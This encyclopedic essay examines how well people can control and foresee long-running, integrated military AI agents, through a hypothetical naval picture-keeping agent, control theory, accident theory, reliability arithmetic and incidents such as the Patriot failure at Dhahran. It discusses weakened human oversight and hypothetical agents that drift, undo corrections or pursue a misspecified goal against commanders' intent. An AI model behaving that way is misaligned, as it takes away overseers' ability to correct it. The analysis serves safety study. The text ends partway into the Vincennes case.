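# Controllability and foreseeability of long-running, integrated autonomous military AI systems

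## What these systems are and what it means to control or foresee them

A long-running, integrated autonomous military AI system is one that armed forces connect to many other systems (sensors, databases, weapons, other AI) and leave to work for hours, days or months without approving each step. Some of these systems guide weapons. A growing number work in command and control, which covers a commander's direction of forces and the people and systems that carry it out. Debate about these systems focuses on their controllability and foreseeability. Controllability is the degree to which responsible people can know what a system is doing, change it and stop it before it causes harm. Foreseeability is the degree to which those people could know in advance what the system may do and what effects it may have.

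Militaries have used software to support decisions since the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). The early programs relied on hand-built decision trees, and machine learning later replaced many of the hand-written rules with patterns drawn from data. The newest systems are agents, which combine an AI model with memory, tools and a control loop to pursue a goal over many steps.

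### An agent that keeps the naval picture

A naval task group is a set of ships and aircraft under one commander. Its officers work from a common operating picture, a shared display of the ships, aircraft and submarines around them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that maintains this picture. The agent takes in data from surface radar, airborne surveillance and submarine acoustic sensors, along with reports from allies. It judges where the picture is weakest and queries whichever platform seems most likely to fill the gap. The agent keeps running when one shift of officers relieves another, and the incoming officers inherit its picture.

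The agent in the scenario is a closed-loop system, meaning that it senses, decides, acts and then reacts to the results of its own actions without waiting for a person. It requests a radar sweep from a patrol aircraft, reads the return, updates the picture and uses the new picture to choose the next sweep. If it requested a sweep every ten minutes regardless of what the last one had shown, the loop would be open, because the result of one action would not affect the next. If the agent instead pointed out the gap to an officer, who ordered the sweep and read the result, there would be feedback, but it would run through a person.

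No weapon fires in this loop, but its actions still have consequences, because an aircraft sweeping north cannot sweep south at the same time. Richard and colleagues point out that the completeness of the picture comes to depend partly on the agent's own assessment of what is missing. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the general hazard that if commanders see the effects of a decision only through the data systems that shaped it, they infer outcomes instead of observing them, and the loop can end up confirming the assumptions built into it.

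A system is integrated when it is connected to other systems that supply its data or act on its output. The naval agent inherits the faults of every radar and allied report it uses. A weapons crew, a planning staff ashore and perhaps another AI agent all work from its picture, so if it wrongly marks a fishing boat as a missile craft, the error reaches all of them. The agent can also be connected to new databases, platforms and tools after testers have certified it. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes treating the connected kill chain, the steps that lead from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Under that proposal, an agent that cannot fire a weapon itself may still be part of one.

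Running time is how long a system works without being reset. It matters mainly because of what builds up in that time. In the naval scenario, the agent passes on its own inferences and the observations behind them without marking which is which. An officer who comes on watch at four in the morning may read "merchant ship" without being able to tell whether a lookout saw one or the agent inferred it eight hours earlier. The software version has not changed, so under current practice nobody has a reason to test the system again.

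A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps, tool uses and decisions in one run of an agent. Each step affects the next, so a small early difference can lead two runs from the same starting point to different outcomes. Drift is a change in a system's behaviour or working goal during use, without a declared change to the system. An agent's running time is different from its time horizon, which measures capability as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the agent completes in half of its attempts. An agent with a time horizon of one hour can still run for a month by doing one short task after another.

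### Model, agent and deployed system

Richard and colleagues distinguish three levels, each nested in the next. The model interprets, reasons and selects actions. In the naval case, it might classify a vessel from a sonar report. The agent is the model plus its memory, its tools and the loop that calls the model repeatedly. The deployed system consists of the agents, their operators and the organisation around them: the watch officers, the commander, the allied staffs and the rules they follow.

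People often use evidence about one level to make claims about another. A developer who has tested the model on thousands of sonar reports has learned something about how well it reads them, but much less about what the agent will have stored in memory by the fifth day, and nothing about whether a tired officer will question the agent.

The organisation changes too, even when the technology stays fixed. Richard and colleagues use a scheme from command theory that describes any command arrangement by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. The naval agent changes all three. It takes over an officer's decision about which sensor to use next, often without any order that transfers the decision. Its memory also gives each new watch context that earlier watches never had.

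The military also uses "control" in a sense that is easily confused with controllability. A commander sets the intent and starting conditions, which is command, and then adjusts those conditions as events unfold, which is control. When the agent redirects a patrol aircraft, it does some of the commander's controlling, whether or not anyone controls the agent.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human involvement by where the human is relative to the loop. With a human in the loop, the system waits for someone to approve each consequential act. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while someone watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the system has started.

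The Pentagon instead defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This expressly includes weapons with a human "on the loop", meaning an operator who supervises the weapon and can override it. The earlier version of the policy did not contain the phrase "human in the loop", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, although a defence news site had reported such a requirement as official.

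Even when people use these labels carefully, each one applies to only one decision at a time. The task group might keep a human in the loop for firing a missile, on the loop for identifying contacts, and out of the loop for choosing which sensor to query at a given moment. These decisions depend on one another, because the officer who approves the missile relies on a picture that the agent assembled from sensors it chose.

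Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee that the person has influence either. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent proposes reassignments of military units all day. The agent's rate of output, not the size of the staff, determines how many proposals each officer must check. Approval rates rise both when the agent improves and when approval becomes a habit, so a high rate is not evidence of careful review. Annett and Giordano similarly note that people keep the authority to decide while the system ranks, frames and narrows the options that reach them.

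People can retain control over a weapon even when they are "out of the loop." A crew that fires a homing missile may be unable to recall it, but the crew chose when to fire and into what area, and the flight is short.

### Four conditions of control

A more useful description asks what a supervisor needs in order to prevent a particular harm. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, gives two conditions. The system must be able to represent its state to a controller, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions. The specification defines a controller as an authorised human "or another external agent", so a system could meet both conditions with no person involved. Richard and colleagues approach the matter from the human side, and ask whether an operator has the awareness,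 the authority and the time to intervene. Put together, the two accounts yield four conditions:

- **Knowledge of the system's state.** The watch officer needs to see more than the map. What is the agent querying, what has it inferred, and what goal is it working towards? ISO/IEC class uncertain states as unsafe ones, which is a demanding rule for an agent whose memory may hold weeks of notes.
- **A correction that takes effect.** If the officer relabels a contact, the new label has to reach the agent, change what the agent does next, and replace the copies on other ships. Richard and colleagues warn that what an agent has retained may persist even after attempts to correct it.
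- **Time to use the correction.** Noticing the error, deciding what to do and waiting for the correction to work must together take less time than the error needs to cause harm.
- **Authority to use it.** A junior officer may spot the mistake and lack the standing to overrule a picture that the commander and three allied navies rely on.

Control requires every condition to be met. If the officer sees the error, knows the remedy and has the rank to order it, but needs forty seconds when the weapons crew will act in twenty, the officer has no control over that harm. Each condition also varies from hour to hour. ISO/IEC use the term "out of control state" for an unsafe state in which a system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. They list interrupted communications among the causes, and such interruptions are common at sea in wartime.

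Stopping the agent altogether satisfies the second condition, but it uses up resources and has side effects, which the specification calls the "cost of control". A task group that switches off its agent in the middle of an engagement may have no usable picture of the situation until the staff rebuild one by hand. Officers who know this will lose time hesitating before they switch it off.

These practical conditions do not settle the legal dispute over meaningful human control, the standard that people must have real, informed influence over each use of force.

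### Foreseeing, predicting and explaining

Writers on military AI disagree on terminology. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) uses "predictability" to mean how well people can tell beforehand what a system will do, which is close to foreseeability. It helps to use "predictability" more narrowly, for how regularly a system behaves.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates regularity with six imaginary self-driving cars on roads that vary in fog and number of bends. All six have the same average performance, 62.5%. The first car's results depend mainly on how winding the road is and the second's on fog, so a simple curve with one variable forecasts each well. Forecasting the next two requires both variables. The last two show no simple pattern, and perhaps no pattern at all. An owner who knows the pattern in a car's results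 can tell which trips to avoid, but the average alone does not help with that decision.

Regular behaviour helps people only if they have identified the pattern. Suppose the naval agent always accepts the identity that a ship broadcasts. Its behaviour is highly predictable, but if nobody has tested it against a ship with a faulty transmitter, the resulting error will come as a surprise. Outcomes can also be foreseeable without being predictable. Nobody can predict a single throw of a die, for example, but anyone can list the six results and prepare for each. Foreseeability concerns that range of possible behaviour and its effects. The effect of a wrong label depends on which people and systems are connected to the picture, so people can foresee a model's errors fairly well and still fail to foresee what the deployed system will do with them.

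Foreseeability also depends on what people could have known. In its discussion of legal liability, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* frames the test as whether any available and conceivable diligent method could have predicted the harm. Under this test, designers are not excused merely because they did not predict it.

A third property is understandability, which is whether people can explain why a system did what it did. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, pairs it with predictability, so that AI should do what people expect and for reasons they can understand. A system can have one property without the other. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel, and argues that the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, not whether anyone can explain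 it afterwards. Similarly, an inquiry might establish exactly why the naval agent left the southern sector unwatched, which could improve the next deployment but would come too late to help with this one.

Taddeo and colleagues argue that even a system free of detectable errors can produce outcomes that are formally correct but unwanted, and unforeseeable at deployment. For example, an agent ordered to keep the surveillance picture complete might move the last aircraft out of a quiet sector if its instructions did not include the commander's political reasons for watching that sector.

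Commanders need to foresee how often, and in what circumstances, the picture will miss or misidentify a contact, and what others will do as a result, without having to predict every step the agent takes. Engineers set out a judgement about such errors and their effects in an assurance case, which consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that links the two.

### Older weapons and newer agents on two scales

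Wood and colleagues object to discussing "military AI" in general, because a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. One way to sort the types is by how integrated they are and how long they run. The placements below are rough, and individual designs vary.

| System | Integration | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | Very low: often only its own sensors | Months or years, with little change in behaviour |
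| Automatic gun against incoming missiles | Low to moderate: its own radar, some links to the ship | Hours on alert, seconds per engagement |
| Drone that uses AI for the last stretch to a target | Low once its link is lost | Seconds to minutes |
| Drone swarm | High among its members | Minutes to hours |
| Data platform that fuses many sensors for analysts | High | Continuous, but people set the alerts and ask the questions |
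| Naval picture agent | High, and able to grow | Days to months, with memory |

Weapons with low integration can still be dangerous. A mine may fail to distinguish a warship from a ferry, and the crew that laid it usually cannot disable it remotely. With so little control afterwards, preventing unintended harm depends almost entirely on foreseeing where the mine will lie, what will set it off and which ships will pass. That is at least feasible, because the mine has few connections to other systems and does not learn new behaviour. The automatic gun leaves people too little time to approve each shot, but its task is narrow and its crew can switch it off between attacks. AI guidance for what Wood and colleagues call "last mile targeting" suits drones that have limited autonomy or lose contact with their operators, and the period without control is short by design.

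The naval agent is both highly integrated and long-running. It has more connections through which errors can enter or spread, and more time in which its memory can drift from what anyone tested. Its supervisors need strong control because they have limited ability to foresee its behavior, but the same two features make all four conditions of control harder to meet.

Procurement is moving in this direction. In June 2026 the United States launched Agent Network. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. According to the same announcement, Agent Network does not itself select or strike targets and will undergo "rigorous testing". It builds on the technology behind the Maven Smart System, a data and targeting platform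 that had more than 100,000 users by September, as Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. By then Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to an official quoted in Croxton's (2026) *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. It is therefore fairly clear how integrated Agent Network is, but not how long-running, because the announcement gives no indication of how long an agent runs before a fresh start or what it remembers from one day to the next.

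## Theory: why control weakens with delay, integration and time

Most of the theory that bears on agents like the naval one predates them. Control engineers worked out decades ago why late corrections go wrong, and sociologists began to study accidents in closely connected systems after the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident. The method for calculating how the chance of failure grows with running time comes from reliability engineering. Little of this theory depends on how an AI model works inside, so it applies to the naval agent and its successors.

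### Late corrections

Suppose the naval agent sends ten more patrol flights a day to the northern sector than the commander wants. Once in every planning cycle the staff reads a report of the excess and orders a change. A simple equation for this kind of correction is

x(t+1) = x(t) − k · x(t−d)

Here x is the error (the excess flights), t counts planning cycles, k is the strength of the correction, and d is the delay (the age of the report in cycles). With k = 0.8 and a fresh report, the staff sees ten extra flights, cuts eight and leaves two. In the next cycle it cuts 80% of those two, and the excess soon disappears.

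If the reports are two cycles old, the staff at first sees no excess and does nothing. Then a report shows ten extra flights and the staff cuts eight. Only two remain, but the next two reports still show ten, so the staff cuts eight more each time, leaving the north fourteen flights short. The staff then adds flights to make up the shortage, again using old information, and creates an excess larger than the shortage.

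| Age of the report | Start | After 2 cycles | After 4 | After 6 | After 8 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh (d = 0) | 10 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One cycle (d = 1) | 10 | 2.0 | −7.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 | −3.8 |
| Two cycles (d = 2) | 10 | 10 | −6.0 | −15.6 | 0.4 | 21.5 |

When reports are one cycle old, the error also swings past zero, but the swings shrink; when reports are two cycles old, they grow without limit. *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-X_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$* (Matsunaga, 1999) gives the exact boundary, crediting it to earlier work by Levin and May and by Kuruklis. With a delay of d cycles, the error dies away only if the correction k lies between 0 and 2 sin(π/(2(2d+1))). That upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one cycle and 0.618 with a delay of two, so a correction of 0.8 is below the first two limits but above the third.

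The staff can restore stability by making smaller corrections, but the error then shrinks more slowly. With a delay of two cycles, the staff can remove at most 4/27 (about 15%) of the reported error each time without overshooting. It then needs six cycles to bring ten excess flights below five, because reports arrive late and each correction has to be small.

Instability can also take time to appear. *Control-theoretic dynamic voltage scaling for embedded controllers* (2008) describes simulations of a processor that ran three control loops and slowed down to save power. One power-saving scheme lengthened the control delays slightly and made control slightly worse. Under another, control stayed good for nine seconds before the system became unstable, so an eight-second test would have missed the problem.

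The equation has one error, one corrector and a fixed delay, whereas a task group's communications come and go. It also assumes that staff ignore the cuts they have already ordered. Competent officers would remember those cuts and not repeat them, which removes much of the danger as long as they are right about how the agent will respond. The agent might instead treat the cut as a new gap in its picture and send the flights back. Even a stable correction can come too late, for example if a missile arrives in the fourth cycle, and the equation does not account for such deadlines.

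### Loops that work alone and fail together

Integration adds possible connections faster than it adds parts. A system with n parts has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, so ten parts give 45 pairs and fifty give 1,225. Adding one more part to the fifty creates another fifty possible pairs.

Most possible pairs never matter. Designers can connect fifty parts with only 49 links by using one part as a central hub. But parts also affect each other in ways that the design doesn't show as links, such as by sharing fuel, radio frequencies or one commander's attention. The formula counts all the pairs that somebody would have to check to rule out such effects.

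Pairs in which both members are correcting something cause the most trouble for control. Abdelzaher (2008), in *Energy Management and Adaptive Behavior*, gives an example from web servers. One control loop saves power by slowing the processor when the server has little to do. A second protects users from long waits by admitting fewer requests when responses become slow. Each works well alone. When both run on a quiet server, the first loop slows the processor, responses take longer, and the second loop turns requests away. The server then has even less to do, so the first loop slows the processor again, and the server does less and less work even though both loops operate as designed.

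Abdelzaher detects such conflicts by drawing an arrow for each effect and marking it plus if the two quantities rise together and minus if one falls as the other rises. A loop corrects itself if its signs multiply to a minus and amplifies changes if they multiply to a plus. The signs in each server loop multiply to a minus, so each loop corrects itself. The longer path through both loops has two minuses and two pluses, which multiply to a plus, so it amplifies changes.

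Heo, Henriksson and colleagues (2007) used this method in *Integrating Adaptive Components* to predict a conflict between two energy-saving policies on a farm of 17 servers. One policy switched off idle machines and the other slowed processors. Each saved energy alone, but the combination used more. Coordinating the two cut consumption by more than half when the workload was not high. So engineers can foresee some interactions, provided they know what each loop measures and how it responds.

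However, a minus sign is not enough for safety when reports are delayed. Suppose one loop in the task group trims excess patrol flights, and another relieves a fuel shortage by calling in tanker aircraft. Cutting patrols also eases the fuel shortage, while calling in tankers adds flights. Suppose also that, with both errors measured on a common scale, each loop removes 70% of its own reported error per cycle and shifts the other error by 40% of that same reported error. With fresh reports, the combined error halves every cycle. With reports one cycle old, either loop would still settle if it ran alone, but together they make the errors grow by about 6% a cycle. This happens because the pair's combined strength is 0.81, which exceeds the limit of 0.69 given by a theorem Matsunaga proves for such pairs. For separate loops, the limit would be 1.

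Engineers of telephone networks now face this problem with AI controllers. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026), a review of the field, describes one controller that shuts down capacity to save energy and another that adds capacity to keep delays short. Each can act correctly for its own objective while the two oscillate or keep undoing each other's work. Mapping how the controllers affect each other is harder here because the logic behind a learned controller's responses may not be visible. The review supports the mechanism but does not report how often such conflicts happen.

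Belter and Głąbowski add that a decision is acceptable only under assumptions about the state of the network, and that another controller can change that state before anyone carries the decision out. In the naval case, a commander might let the agent move the last aircraft out of the south because a frigate covers the area. If a logistics agent sends the frigate to refuel ten minutes later, the south is left empty, even though both orders were sound when they were approved.

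### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow turned observations of this kind into a general theory of accidents based on two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, a paper on systems safety, defines interactive complexity as the potential for unfamiliar, unplanned or unexpected interactions between components. Tight coupling means that a problem in one part spreads to the next with little slack to absorb it. Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable, and in that sense "normal", in systems with both properties.

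Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* charts industries by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. An assembly line is linear, because a failure halfway along it does not interact unexpectedly with other parts. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to sort out problems. Nuclear plants and military early-warning systems are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow expects system accidents in them.

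Three Mile Island was his model case. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes the accident in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed on their line, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. Its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes.

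Each of these faults was preventable, but Perrow calls such accidents unavoidable because of the many ways faults can combine. If an accident needs four parts to fail together, there are 230,300 possible combinations in a system of fifty parts, and no test programme can try them all. More safeguards do not necessarily help. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that warnings and backups add complexity and can create new kinds of accident; at Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown.

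Another problem is organisational, as *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains. A tightly coupled system needs central authority, because small mishaps escalate before a committee can meet, but a complex system needs decisions by people on the spot who understand the equipment. In Perrow's view, an organisation cannot fully satisfy both demands.

The theory does not predict when an accident will happen, a weakness its supporters tend to pass over. An accident seems to confirm it, but thirty years without one do not refute it, because one could still happen. The theory is more useful for comparing systems. Other things being equal, a system with more hidden interactions and less slack should have more accidents that nobody foresaw.

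### Scharre's argument about autonomous weapons

Scharre applies this comparison to weapons. He focuses on damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. This depends on the system's task, where it operates, how long correction takes after a failure, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

He compares weapons that could all use the same seeker to find enemy radars. A homing missile such as the American HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. If its seeker misidentifies targets, the missile can hit the wrong object only if one is in front of it during that short flight. The Israeli Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across a wrong target, though each Harpy can still hit only one. A hypothetical autonomous drone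 with several missiles could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and repeat the mistake until it ran out of ammunition. If a person had to approve each of the drone's targets, its potential damage would fall to roughly that of the HARM. The same software flaw can therefore do very different amounts of damage, depending on how much the weapon can do before a person intervenes.

Scharre then multiplies this by the number of weapons in service. Thousands of soldiers rarely make the same mistake in the same way at the same moment, but copies of one program can. A fleet of autonomous weapons might therefore have a lower error rate than human crews and still carry a greater risk of mass casualties among friendly forces.

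Interactions with an enemy's systems are harder to foresee because opponents do not share their algorithms. Scharre's example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% within minutes. Investigators still disagreed about the cause when he wrote, but several analyses found that automated trading programs had at least made it worse. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Scharre notes that war has no regulator who could call a halt for both sides.

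The argument is strongest for weapons that can attack repeatedly without contact with a person, and it applies less well to the naval agent. An agent that distributes a picture of the situation has no ammunition to run out of, so no physical limit stops its errors, but those errors do harm only through the people and weapons that act on them. Scharre's confidence in the person as a fail-safe also depends, as he says in a footnote, on the operator receiving enough information to make an informed decision and not merely approving as a formality.

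### Aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons

Perrow's pessimism drew a reply from researchers who had studied organisations that seemed to cope. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examines flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where crews do dangerous technical work under tight coupling and time pressure. Earlier studies expected most organisations to fail spectacularly at some point under such conditions. The work is so complex that nobody on or off the ship can know all the tasks and their order. Yet the Navy's nuclear carrier and submarine communities have excellent safety records, as *Machine Failing* notes.

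The explanation is largely that authority can shift. Rochlin and colleagues were surprised by how flexible a carrier was from day to day, since its formal hierarchy is steep and they had expected it to run by the book. High-reliability theorists argue that such organisations defer to whoever has the relevant expertise, learn from small failures, and centralise or decentralise authority as the situation requires. This directly answers Perrow's organisational problem, because a crew that can switch between central and local control need not choose one permanently.

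It is less clear how widely the answer applies. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same tradition, concedes that the original studies covered parts of larger organisations and may not represent the whole. Flight operations, for example, are only one of a carrier's many activities. Good habits can also be lost quickly. APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, describes how a culture of reliability aboard the submarine *Greeneville* broke down within hours, when the sonar operator and a control technician did not question their commanding officer although their jobs required it.

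The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because few organisations have had more money, discipline and reason to prevent accidents. Sagan found a series of near-accidents and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better, although the lack of any accidental nuclear explosion fits the high-reliability view. *Machine Failing* describes a near-accident from 1979, when data from a training tape entered the missile-warning computers at the same time as a momentary circuit fault occurred in a ground station. In response, the United States began preparing to retaliate for a Soviet attack that had not happened.

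Both theories start when a system enters service, which *Machine Failing* argues is too late. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which the concept stage accounted for 70 to 90% of the decisions that affected safety. Some failures that look like Perrow's normal accidents were therefore fixable, such as the Patriot clock error of 1991, which specialists already understood and had a patch for. A force that calls every software accident "normal" may stop looking for faults it could fix.

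The carrier studies offer qualified encouragement to a force that adopts agents. Rochlin and colleagues attribute modern flight operations as much to their history and continuity as to their design. Crews had decades to learn what goes wrong on a flight deck. A watch team has no comparable history to learn from if its agent's tools and connections change every few months.

### Hours of exposure

The longer an agent runs, the more likely it is to fail at least once, even if its hazard stays constant. The hazard here is the chance that the agent fails in the next hour, given that it has not failed yet. Suppose it is 0.1%. The chance of running for h hours without a failure is then 0.999ʰ, so the chance of at least one failure is about 7% over 72 hours and about 51% over 30 days (720 hours). Reducing the hazard to 0.01% would bring the 30-day figure down to about 7%, so running the agent ten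 times as long offsets a tenfold improvement in reliability.

A constant hazard is the simplest assumption and seldom the right one. The table shows what happens when it changes.

| Assumption | Chance of a harmful failure in 72 hours | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 0.1% an hour | 7% | 51% |
| The same, but the crew repairs nine failures in ten before they do harm | 0.7% | 7% |
| The hazard starts at 0.1% and climbs steadily by a further 0.1 points every three days | 10% | 99% |
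| The same climb, but the crew restarts the agent every three days | 10% | 66% |

As the second row shows, recovery can make a system safe to use even if it fails often. But the crew has to find and repair each failure in time, and a crew working from old reports will do so for fewer than nine in ten failures.

The third row represents the build-up in the agent's memory of inferences not marked as such. Restarting the agent removes this build-up but also discards useful context, leaving the next watch with less information. If the agent retains corrections as reliably as mistakes, its hazard may fall with time. Experiments with agents on long tasks have begun to measure whether the hazard rises or falls.

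For the same individual failure rate, correlated errors make failures less frequent but cause more agents to fail at once. If twenty agents, each with the constant hazard of 0.1% per hour, run for 72 hours and fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 76%, and the chance that all of them fail is negligible. If they are copies with the same flaw and the same trigger, the chance of any failure drops to 7%, but all twenty then fail together. The average number of failures is 1.4 in both cases, so a navy that tracked only the average could not distinguish losing one ship's picture now and then from losing every ship's picture at once, more rarely.

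Shared flaws weaken backups for the same reason. A second agent that misses one error in ten, independently of the first, cuts the hazard tenfold, but a copy of the first agent may accept nearly everything the original got wrong.

### A machine faster than its supervisor

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argues that people may take longer to understand a machine than the machine takes to finish its task, even if they can eventually understand anything they build. Their criticism of the machine then comes too late to matter. He compares this to a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit the wall.

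Wiener next argues that human control works by feedback, so a supervisor needs both a switch that would change the machine's course and the information to know when to use it. He compares two patients who cannot stand up. One is paralysed, and the other has ataxia, a condition in which his muscles work but he receives no sense of where his limbs are.

He had some evidence that machines could outplay their makers. Draughts programs of the day learned to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, sometimes with unforeseen tactics. He also worried about a machine that learned to fight from war games. If the game's rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

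One of his examples shows that control can fail even when the machine is slow enough to stop. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He had plenty of time to stop it, but he didn't know that the bottles were not selling. Missing information does the same damage as speed, because both let the machine get further before someone corrects it.

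In the delay equation, d is measured in the machine's steps, not in minutes, so a supervisor who takes two minutes to respond is one step behind a system that acts every two minutes and twelve steps behind one that acts every ten seconds. The largest stable correction per step falls from 1 to about 0.13. Over two minutes the supervisor can therefore correct about as much as before, so the faster system is not necessarily less stable. But it completes twelve actions before the first correction takes effect, and stability does not help if any of them is irreversible.

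Wiener wanted human understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance. Another approach is to set limits in advance, which does not require anyone to react quickly. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by a peace research institute and the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) observe that because an autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger it, its user does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. They recommend, among other controls, that the user limit the type of target, the area and the duration beforehand. A two-hour limit on a weapon holds even if its supervisor is asleep. Such limits suit a munition better than they suit an agent that commanders value because it keeps running.

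### The numbers that theory leaves open

All these results depend on values that must be measured, and small differences in those values can reverse the result. With a correction of 0.8, the staff's error shrinks over time if the delay is one cycle but keeps growing if it is two. An officer who knows only that reports are "a cycle or two" old cannot tell which will happen. Jamming, a change of watch or a busy hour can move the delay from one cycle to two within an afternoon.

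Coupling is even harder to measure. It has no agreed unit, and Perrow placed industries on his chart by judgement. An engineer can count the data links between the naval agent and other systems, but the count will omit coupling through the frigate's fuel or the commander's habit of checking one screen before the rest. It will also go out of date when an ally joins the network.

The hazard, or chance of failure per hour, matters most for long runs, and theory constrains it less than any other value. A month-long run has a 7% chance of failing if the hazard is 0.01% an hour, and is almost certain to fail if it is 1%. An agent with either hazard could perform well through an afternoon's demonstration. Scharre warns that designers of complex, tightly coupled systems often cannot predict the accident rate accurately, because some of the ways the system can fail are still hidden from them.

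## The record of military systems in use

No armed force has published an operating history for an agent like the one that keeps the naval picture. The nearest evidence comes from the air-defence systems of the 1980s and 1990s and from the AI tools that armies have recently adopted. Official investigators could reconstruct some of the older accidents second by second from recorded data. For the newer systems, the public mostly relies on statements from manufacturers, anonymous officers and defence ministries.

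### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery was protecting the air base there, but it never fired. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, it failed because its time calculation became less accurate the longer the battery ran, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

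A Patriot radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next and sets a "range gate", a limited area around that point. It then processes only what appears inside the gate. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer ignores the missile.

The prediction depends on the time. The Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer converted the count into seconds using registers only 24 bits long. One tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, just as one third cannot be written exactly in decimals, so the conversion lost about a millionth of a second for every second the system ran.

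| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that the slow clock caused harm because programmers had put a more accurate time conversion into only some parts of the software. The prediction uses the interval between two radar detections, so if both times had been wrong by the same amount, the errors would have cancelled. Instead, the computer was subtracting a slightly wrong time from a nearly correct one.

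The Patriot lost its target once the range gate had shifted by 50%, which took about 20 hours. The hazard from this fault was therefore close to zero for most of the first day and very high after that. After a trial lasting one working day, the Patriot would still have been able to track a Scud.

The Army had most of the information it needed two weeks before the attack. The Patriot was designed to move often and to run for only a few hours in one place, but in the Gulf it stayed in fixed positions. It had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders declined to attach portable ones because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February the Army office in charge of the Patriot received their data, which showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Engineers released a correction on 16 February.

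Nobody used the Israeli figure to calculate how long a battery could safely run, although a 20% shift after eight hours implies a 50% shift after twenty. On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" without specifying a number of hours, because officials presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose its targets. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

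The crew could have removed the error by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. They had several days to do so but did not know they needed to. An agent's supervisors would have a harder problem, because the errors that build up in its memory follow no known formula and restarting it is much more disruptive.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew believed that an F-14 fighter was descending towards them. The airliner was climbing along a civil air route. The cruiser's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and shares the tracks with other ships, had correctly recorded the airliner's altitude and civilian transponder code.

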